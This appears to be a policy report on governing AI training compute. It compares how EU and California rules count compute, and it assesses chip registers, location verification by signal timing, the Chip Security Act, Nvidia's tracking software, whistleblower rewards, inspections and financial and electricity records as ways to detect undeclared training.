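A regulator watching clusters would have missed INTELLECT-2's contributors and might have missed the central machines. The regulator could still have found the project, because it had a known operator and recorded contributions on a ledger. In a large company's data centre, the power used for reinforcement learning is easy to see, but the work is hard to recognise as training. Most of the chips run the model much as they would for paying customers, so a classifier that separates training from inference could label their work as inference.

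### Extra computation when a model answers

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research in which using ten times as much compute per answer often helped as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. OpenAI has shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. These methods work best on problems with checkable answers, and many stop helping beyond some point.

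Using far more computation to answer a few important questions takes little hardware. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training takes. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second on one H100 at 40% utilisation. With 10,000 times as much computation, it takes about 83 minutes. The 750 H100s allowed under the November 2026 remote-access rule could produce about 13,000 answers a day at this higher level of computation. Real systems would probably produce fewer, since generating text depends heavily on memory speed.

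From outside, the regulator would see a small data centre running a model, if it noticed the site at all. This computation does not count toward any training threshold.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on text generated by a stronger parent model. Suppose a parent with a trillion parameters generates 10 billion tokens to train a student with 32 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the student takes about a tenth of that. Seven H100s could do both in 90 days.

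The regulator may have seen the large run that produced the parent model, but it has almost no chance of seeing the student model's training. If the parent runs on another company's servers, that company is better placed to notice because it has a record of who bought the text.

Ord describes a more ambitious version, in which a laboratory lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After 40 days it played at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead, and far better with search. Ord says it is not at all clear that this would work for language models. If it did, a regulator would see that a laboratory's chips were busy for months, but not how quickly the model was improving.

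### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate cumulative compute for the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

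| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose parameters the developer combines or builds on | Training separate models that score attempts |
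| | Safety tests, and experiments that only taught the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. An operation counts the same at any numerical precision, which avoids the ambiguity in the American cluster threshold. The developer's compute estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

Work that a developer does on its own model after pre-training counts as part of the same model, even after release. A developer whose model starts below the compute threshold must therefore keep a running total and notify the Commission if later reinforcement learning raises the total above it.

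Excluding the parent model's compute is practical, because a developer training on another company's outputs may not know how much compute was used to train the parent. But it also leaves out most of the compute behind the new model's abilities. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to include the parent's compute when measuring training compute, but does not settle it.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company's duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

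The rule gives an odd result for large models such as Llama 3.1, where a third of the training compute, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, is more than the amount that would make a newly trained model presumptively a systemic risk. A company would need about 4,100 H100s for 90 days to use that much compute. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, 320 H100s would be enough to reach a third in the same time.

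The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, and says it is meant to prepare for larger ones. But much smaller modifications can matter. Removing Llama 2's safety training, for example, cost $200. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have materially changed open-weight models' capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. A regulator watching clusters would also miss this work, because it needs few chips.

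### What California counts

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

A company is a "frontier developer" if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that makes a small change to someone else's very large model is therefore probably not covered, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether the original training run counts toward its total. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

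### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data with a larger model, then discards nine tenths of the text. Scoring models and safety tests take 1 × 10^24. The larger model took 5 × 10^25 to train.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
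|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus only the synthetic data it kept | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything the EU guidelines include | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The EU count, if the synthetic data were public | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything, including the larger model | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even under the EU rules the answer is uncertain, because with a 30% margin of error a developer could estimate 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith and conclude that it did not have to notify. If every figure were ten times larger, the items California lists would total 8 × 10^25, below its threshold, while the EU's method would give 1.1 × 10^26.

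A regulator monitoring clusters would have little useful evidence. The work included in the EU count would occupy about 3,500 H100s for 90 days, and the developer could generate the synthetic data at one site and train the model at another.

### Ord's argument and the reply

Ord argues that extra computation at the time of use could break the whole approach of regulating by training thresholds. He offers a rule of thumb for the effective training compute of a model that thinks for longer:

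effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in added inference

A model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its pre-training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, even though it would perform like a model trained with well over California's threshold. Operators can also divide inference among many sites much more easily than training, so governments would learn less by tracking the largest data centres.

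If the threshold included inference, the same model would be above or below it depending on how someone used it, so officials would have to regulate uses as well as models. Ord suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would be more complicated, and it would probably now cover a large number of models.

He also worries about models that a laboratory uses only internally, because the AI Act's duties depend on deployment. Later rules cover part of this gap. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. SB 53 requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

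The main reply is that using a model heavily also takes a lot of hardware. Kryś and colleagues point out that running even an open-weight model at scale takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters that most people cannot afford. Ord also notes in an appendix that commercial frontier systems apparently use more compute serving customers than they used in training. Ten million of the 83-minute answers described above would take about 580,000 H100s running all day, roughly half the capacity of Colossus 2. Ord accepts that such costs would also make stolen or published models less useful to whoever obtained them.

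This answer works well for a commercial service and for reinforcement learning at a leading laboratory, but not for someone who needs only a few thousand very good outputs, for example to find flaws in a particular piece of software. A regulator who can see a large fleet of chips also cannot tell from that alone which model is running on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for preliminary screening but incomplete without rules on inference.

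A count of a company's chips still gives an upper limit on the compute the company can use. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a company can perform at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, however it divides them between pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering questions. The limit does not include compute that someone else has put into a parent model or an open-weight model.

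## Tracking individual chips when clusters can no longer be seen

A chip register lists every advanced AI chip with its owner and location. An owner's total is the same whether the chips are in one building or forty, so a regime built on a register would keep working if developers moved training to sites too small to find. An authority would know where the chips are and who owns them, but not what they are being used for.

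### How a register would work

A chip-level regime needs four steps:

1. The seller records each chip's serial number, its first buyer and the site where the buyer will install it.
2. Owners report whenever they sell a chip, move it to another site or scrap it. They also have to prove the scrapping, since an owner could otherwise write off a chip that still works.
3. The authority, or a company acting for it, carries out location verification, which means checking by signal timing, inspection or audit that a chip is where its owner says it is.
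4. When a chip goes missing, the authority asks the owner to explain, inspects the site if the answer is unconvincing, and imposes a penalty if the owner diverted the chip.

The US government already collects some of the records for the first step through export licence applications and the monthly reports it introduced in November 2026. The number of chips should not be an obstacle, because Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations outside China by October 2025, and many countries register more vehicles than that.

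*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining location checks with a central register of chips. Without a register, the authority does not know which chips should respond to a check, so it cannot notice when one never does.

Following up on missing chips is harder. If each chip breaks down about once a year, as Douillard and colleagues assumed, a cluster of 32,000 chips has about 88 breakdowns a day, so a chip that stops replying is much more likely to be broken than stolen. An authority would have to wait to see whether the chip replies again, and start with owners who have many unresponsive chips at once.

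### How reply times limit a chip's distance

No signal travels faster than light. If a server at a known place (a landmark server) sends a chip a message and times the reply, it can calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through optical fibre. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. The larger figure is the safe one because radio links carry signals at nearly the speed of light.

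The server also has to confirm that the right chip replied. It sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server checks the signature against the register. Because nobody can predict the number, the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. As long as the key stays secret, no other machine can answer in the chip's place.

Suppose a company in southern Malaysia says its chips are still there, and the authority has a landmark server in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back at the speed of light, and 26 through fibre. If a chip returns a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen.

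A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. Cables rarely run straight, switches and the chip's own calculations add time, and an owner can delay replies deliberately. These delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer, so a sensible rule would require at least one reply fast enough to exclude the restricted countries. The server can try many times and keep the fastest reply. A data centre near a border needs a landmark server close by. If the border is 150 km away, the reply has to arrive within a millisecond.

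With several servers, the authority can estimate a position as well as a maximum distance. A briefing with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven academics and cites 2022 research with a median error below 100 km. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from southern China, but not to detect a chip's move to another customer in the same city. IAPS considers reply timing harder to fake than GPS, though less precise.

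Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different approach, in which machines regularly check that their neighbours are still there. The checks don't show where the machines are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to keep passing them.

### Cost and the comparison with inspections

IAPS estimates that a software-only timing scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each. Investigating the chips that failed the check would cost extra.

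A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), compares three methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to check a chip's location.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Cheap and nearly immediate | Little information on chips in transit or storage |
| Remote video inspection | Needs fewer staff than a visit | Owners can stage the scene or fake the video |
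| On-site inspection | Effective | Expensive and labour-intensive |

Avellar suggests using signal timing for routine checks and following up anomalies by video or in person. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly recommended combining signal timing with a small number of physical inspections. It found signal timing the more cost-effective of the two. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) names Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen as the researchers behind CSET's main report on the subject, *Tracking AI Chips*.

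If the register is reliable, inspectors can detect missing chips with relatively few checks, because they can choose serial numbers from it at random. If 5% of a large site's chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need a sample of 299 for the same chance. Inspectors also have to check that the owner has not moved a serial-number label to another machine, and this check is easier if they can make the chip sign a message in front of them.

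BIS would struggle to do this work alone. Avellar describes its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubts that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough. The report favours methods that exporters or independent auditors could carry out. BIS would first have to set up an accreditation system for those auditors, because none exists.

### The Chip Security Act

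Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with smuggling. A July 2025 draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department one year to require location verification for advanced AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The draft lists these acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
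- periodic certification by an American company that it can account for all its chips, if it keeps secure control of them;
- signal timing with a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify a location "with significant confidence".

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text a House committee approved in March 2026 requires only one of the mechanisms and lets Commerce choose which. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip responding to a landmark server. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Commerce could probably solve this by requiring unannounced visits, which "periodic" does not rule out.

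Under the July draft, licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and make licence holders supply the information. The draft does not require Commerce to keep this record, although the other steps depend on it. Commerce could probably use the same power to demand reports of resale and disposal, which the draft does not require.

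The July draft of the Act states only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or weaken its cybersecurity. This doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch or the government from requiring one under another law. Supporters have overstated these limits. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, claims that its text explicitly forbids backdoors.

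The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate does not mention running a register or inspecting data centres, so a full chip-level regime would probably cost more. The estimate also leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, because federal budget law does not count licence conditions as mandates on private companies.

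The Act was still a bill in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the final text was not yet public. Eastland reported that the negotiators had made minimal changes and that the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

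### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia started requiring some foreign customers to use tracking software before Congress had passed the Act. On November 30, 2026, the company said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

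TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program that reads operating data from their servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software supports the H100's generation and the next two, Blackwell and Rubin. On those two, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

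The software was optional at first. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated the software, which estimated a chip's location from communication delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, argued that a voluntary tool was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia made the software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in the region.

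The new requirement addresses much of Jacobs's objection for foreign neoclouds, but not for companies that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, exactly how it will check locations or what happens to customers who refuse, though it can stop supplying them.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1.4% of the 7 million Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 and a smaller share of the total now. BIS would also be relying on Nvidia, which loses sales when it finds a customer breaking the rules.

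### Objections from industry and security researchers

**Location tracking is untested.** In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. According to Infobae, Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

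There is now enough evidence to reject the claim that tracking is unworkable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration of signal timing on H100s, and Nvidia is unlikely to require software that does not work at all. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. It is still partly fair to call tracking untested, because there seems to be no published trial on a large fleet whose owner was trying to cheat.

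**Owners may be able to fake the reply.** Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. The reply would then prove only the key's location. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a register would have to distinguish millions of chips.

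Supporters reply that an imperfect check can still be useful. AI Frontiers argues that early warnings would help BIS decide where to investigate, and Avellar considers a method worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. This is convincing for ordinary smuggling, where a reseller needs to make a profit, but less so for a government that wants one secret cluster and can pay specialists to attack the chips.

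An owner can also disconnect a chip. The authority will then notice only if the register lists the chip and the rules treat a long period without a response as a reason to investigate. Some lawful data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so they would need inspections or a landmark server on site.

**Tracking gives attackers a new way in.** Critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The government abandoned it after security experts warned that others could exploit the same weakness. China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

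The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak if the check is only a signed reply to a random number. The landmark server obtains the chip's identity and the reply time, but no key to the user's data. Nvidia's software collects much more, including how busy each chip is, how much memory bandwidth it uses and how the connections between machines are performing. Jacobs reports that the software cannot disable a chip and that customers can audit its code. Customers still have better reason to worry about this extra data than about the location check, and a law could require the check without the extra data.

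### Chips already in service

Even a perfect location check leaves out chips sold before it begins. Suppose a rule covers every new chip in the world but no old ones. If total computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year and the old chips stay in service, the share covered after t years is:

coverage = 1 − 1 / g^t

Epoch AI estimates that chip sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the rule would cover 60% of it after one year and 84% after two.

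| Yearly growth in capacity | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 2.5 times, with half the old capacity enrolled at the start | 80% | 92% | 97% |

Fast growth therefore removes much of the objection. Software updates for existing chips could help further, but the owners who agree to enrol old chips will mostly be those who aren't hiding anything.

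The Chip Security Act would cover far less compute than the table suggests. It covers chips outside the United States, and the customs-based estimates put only about 18% of the world's AI compute outside both the United States and China. If that share held, the Act would cover about 11% of world compute after one year and 15% after two. The American government could demand records for chips in the United States, as it can from the large cloud companies, but the Act would not apply to chips that China makes for itself.

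Commerce could also wait a year to impose the requirement, until December 2027 if Congress passed the Act in December 2026. At 2.5-fold growth, the 31 million H100-equivalents in service in November 2026 would by then have increased to about 78 million. Even a worldwide rule starting that day would cover none of these, and they would be enough for about 2,400 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents each.

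Better algorithms also make those old chips more useful. Repeating the training run that produced GPT-4 takes about 6,400 H100s for 90 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about 700 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time two years later. Over those two years the covered share would rise to 84%, but the number of uncovered chips would fall only as they wore out. A register that starts now would therefore be much better at limiting future frontier training than at keeping today's capabilities from spreading.

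### What location cannot show

A chip can be where its owner says it is while a restricted company uses it over the internet. TecnoAndroid makes this point about Nvidia's software, but it applies to every location check. An authority still needs the cloud provider's customer records to learn who is using the chip. The authority also cannot tell from a register whether chips at ten sites are training one model together or serving ten unrelated businesses.

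Workload attestation would add signed evidence of what a chip has run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several proposals for checking computing work:

- protected areas inside the chip, known as trusted execution environments;
- small additional chips that monitor traffic to and from memory;
- tamper-proof enclosures around the hardware;
- devices that monitor a cluster's network connections.

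The paper's own method would supply raw evidence of how a cluster used its compute. Someone would still have to check from that evidence whether the developer had described the work correctly and whether the rules allowed it. The method also would not find undeclared chips, so it would need a register or something similar as well.

None of this is ready to replace cluster visibility. Nvidia's current attestation confirms that hardware is genuine and correctly configured, but does not prove that it did not train a particular model. Fleet Intelligence collects operating data similar to what Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, so a government could rely on it only if it came from tamper-resistant hardware.

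Export rules could encourage companies to build that hardware. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting foreign buyers have additional chips, up to a limit of perhaps 1,700, if the chips have a new security certificate. Certified chips could verify their location and meter their use without revealing the customer's data. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act has a milder incentive. Commerce's yearly reports to Congress would include any recommendations for relaxing export rules for chips with approved security mechanisms.

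An operating licence would go further by requiring a chip to check that it had a valid licence before connecting. Foster plans to introduce a bill requiring this in 2027. If the licences expired, a smuggled chip would eventually stop working even if nobody found it, whereas under the Chip Security Act the government would only learn where the chip was. But an attacker who gained control of the licensing system could shut down lawful data centres, so the backdoor objection is much stronger here than for location checks. If the licence check requires new hardware, coverage will start again from zero when the first licensed chips leave the factory.

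## Finding undeclared training through inspections, informants and records

A chip register leaves out chips that nobody declared. To find an undeclared project, a government can look instead for the people who work on it and for the money, goods and electricity it uses.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Three are technical, like the chip security features, network monitors and power sensors already described, and still need a lot of research. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They treat inspections for hidden clusters, financial audits and suppliers' records only as supplements, because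 a determined state could get around them.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Informants can report anything they know about, including hidden buildings, false customer records and undeclared training runs. Many people could know about a training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most builders, technicians and suppliers.

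If each of n people has the same independent chance p of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that any one informed person exposes the project in a given year, is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. A project with 1,254 informed people would then have a 71% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 25% for 287 people and 2% for 20. A government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chance could be much lower.

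Splitting a project between sites usually involves more people, so Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowing to weaken less than inspections as training spreads. But people can report only what they understand, and someone who contributes a machine to an internet training run may not know that the run is illegal. AI systems may also take over engineering work and leave fewer human witnesses, although people would still build the data centres and manage the organisation.

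Interviews can expose a violation that no employee intended to reveal, because colleagues who agree to lie may contradict one another. Interviews also help whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular in-person meetings because a government might otherwise block its employees from contacting inspectors.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

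The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the Commerce Department reward people who report export violations. An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected. Commerce would have 60 days after receiving a report to decide whether it was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. The programme would have to start within 120 days of the act becoming law.

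Foreign citizens would qualify for payment, and informants could report anonymously, though Commerce could require a name before paying. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. But the employee would have to sue in an American court, so this would probably do little to protect a technician at a Malaysian reseller.

People who learn of a violation through compliance or internal-audit work could not normally receive an award, even though they may know the most about a company's customers. One exception applies 120 days after they report the problem internally, but a 90-day training run would be over by then.

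The act covers only export law. An employee at a foreign data centre could report a breach of the November 2026 remote-access rule, but an undeclared training run in Texas usually wouldn't break any export rule. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees of AI companies who report dangers to public safety or national security. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November, after an attempt to fast-track it in September.

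The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on May 20, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a law firm's article, described the act as pending in the House in June. The act is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported in December had been cleared for the defence package.

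### The comparison with the SEC

The act copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that the SEC has awarded informants more than $2.2 billion since Congress created the programme in 2010. Awards are 10% to 30% of penalties, so the tips contributed to penalties of roughly $7 billion to $22 billion. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money.

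Export penalties are usually much smaller, and IAPS's *Issue Brief* puts the median since 2011 at $29 million a year. Even if informants had prompted every case, awards in a median year would have totalled at most about $9 million, compared with an average of around $150 million a year at the SEC. A single large case could still pay an informant well. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine over chips it made for Huawei, and a 30% award would be $300 million. That violation came to light only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart, after TSMC had shipped millions of them.

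The comparison is weakest for small resellers abroad. Commerce may be unable to collect a fine from a Singapore company with no American assets, and an informant receives a share only of what Commerce collects. Cases can also take years. The act's 60-day limit applies only to opening an investigation. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and was still open in November 2026.

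The SEC's totals also don't measure what share of fraud its informants expose, because nobody knows how much goes unreported. There is some evidence that people will report chip smuggling. IAPS reports that an anonymous tip led Singapore's authorities to arrest three people in 2025 in a case involving $390 million worth of AI servers.

### Short-notice inspections

Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with its declared inventory, read activity logs and examine training records. A government needs a legal right of entry to inspect data centres at home and the host country's consent to inspect them abroad. Surprise visits to a rival's data centres would probably require a treaty. Wasil and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country can call for an inspection at short notice if it suspects a violation.

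Staffing limits what the United States can do now. In June 2025 one American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. IAPS reports that BIS then received 23% more funding for 2026 and planned to hire more agents.

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. That many random visits would reach 19% of the 96 large AI data centres in Epoch AI's database. If a secret training run at one of these sites lasted 90 days and left no evidence afterwards, the chance of an inspector arriving during the run would be less than 5%.

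If the developer spread the run over five of the 96 sites, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of them in a year would rise to 65%. If it instead used 20 small sites among 2,000 possible ones, the chance would be 17%. Each small site would also hold less evidence, and inspectors might not realise that it was part of a larger run.

New START inspectors counted weapons at declared bases, but an inspector looking for undeclared training has to establish what a chip did in the past. A chip that trained a secret model last month looks the same as one that served customers. Wasil and colleagues think establishing past use will probably require chips that keep activity logs, so inspections alone are much better at finding undeclared hardware than undeclared training. Inspections also depend heavily on consent. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia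 suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

### Money, imports and electricity

**Financial and supplier records.** Banks can flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and makers of cooling equipment or generators can reveal an undeclared data centre. A cluster of 32,000 H100s costs about $1.4 billion by the earlier hardware-cost method. Renting it for 90 days costs $145–187 million at April 2026 contract prices. Investigators need a subpoena or a reporting law to obtain the records. Banks already report suspicious transactions, so a government could probably ask them within months to look for AI hardware purchases too.

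A developer can also split up its payments, much like someone who splits cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 above which American banks must report them, a crime known as structuring. Depositing $1 million in amounts below $10,000 would take more than 100 deposits. Gathering 32,000 H100s through rentals below the remote-access threshold would take 43 rentals, costing about $3.4–4.3 million each, so investigators would have fewer transactions to connect.

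Banks file reports with one office, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Cloud providers have no equivalent office to report to, and a company may have good commercial reasons to use several providers. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank report that led to arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million in a foreign bribery case. The case shows that such reports can be valuable, but not how often banks catch split payments.

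Customs data can suggest that a country has undeclared data centres if it imports far more chips than its declared ones need. Spreading the chips across many buildings does not weaken this method, as long as officials have complete import records. Officials can already use their own country's export records, but they need foreign cooperation to follow resales. Customs records do not show how buyers use the chips, and they miss chips made in the country where the training takes place.

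**Electricity data.** Officials can use a site's power consumption to estimate the most computing it could have done. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 108 gigawatt-hours, including cooling, whereas the same run on Rubin chips takes 43 to 68. The same amount of electricity could therefore power up to 2.5 times as much computing, and some of it may have gone to other work. Domestic regulators can get the data from power companies, but for sites abroad they would need cooperation or espionage. Spreading the H100 run over 40 sites would reduce the power draw from 50 megawatts at one site to about 1.2 at each.

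Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used electricity data to question China's reported growth. This method works for a whole economy, where unusual customers tend to average out, but not for a single data centre.

### Intelligence work

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computer networks without the target country's consent. They can start looking immediately, though finding a well-placed source may take years. According to Baker and colleagues, the international nuclear inspectorate has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

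A project with many sites is easier for an agency to detect because it has to send more messages and trust more people. An agency has very few opportunities to detect a small team at one secure site. Governments may also refuse to publish evidence that would expose a source, so other countries have to take an accusation on trust.

The next table compares the methods. Apart from the act's 120 days, the start times are rough judgements.

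| Method | Power required | Possible start | Effect of more sites | Effect of more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower awards | New law | 120 days after enactment | Little, unless staff know less | Stronger |
| Interviews | Investigative powers or a treaty | Now at home; years abroad | Little | Stronger, but takes longer |
| Surprise inspections | Right of entry | Months at home; years abroad | Weaker if the sites are small | Little |
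| Financial and supplier records | Subpoena or reporting law | Months | Weaker if orders are separate | Little |
| Customs data | Access to shipping records | Now for exports | Little for national totals | Little |
| Electricity data | Access to power companies' records | Months at home | Much weaker | None |
| Intelligence | Authority to spy | Now | More messages, smaller targets | Stronger |

### Combining imperfect methods

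Wasil and colleagues compare a set of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. Suppose three methods each have a 30% chance of detecting a project in a year. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 66%.

That figure assumes the project remains detectable all year. If the chance of detection is spread evenly over time, the three methods together have only a 23% chance of finding a 90-day run before it ends. Investigators can gain time by looking for preparations, since ordering chips and building a data centre often take much longer than the run.

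The methods are also unlikely to fail independently. A project with a small, loyal staff is hard to detect through whistleblower programmes, interviews or human intelligence. A project that uses domestic chips and state money may escape both customs and financial checks.

Suppose a fraction b of projects has a feature that defeats all three methods. To keep each method's overall first-year detection rate at 30%, its rate for the remaining projects must be 0.3 / (1 − b). The combined rate in the first year is then:

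combined detection = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − 0.3 / (1 − b))^3]

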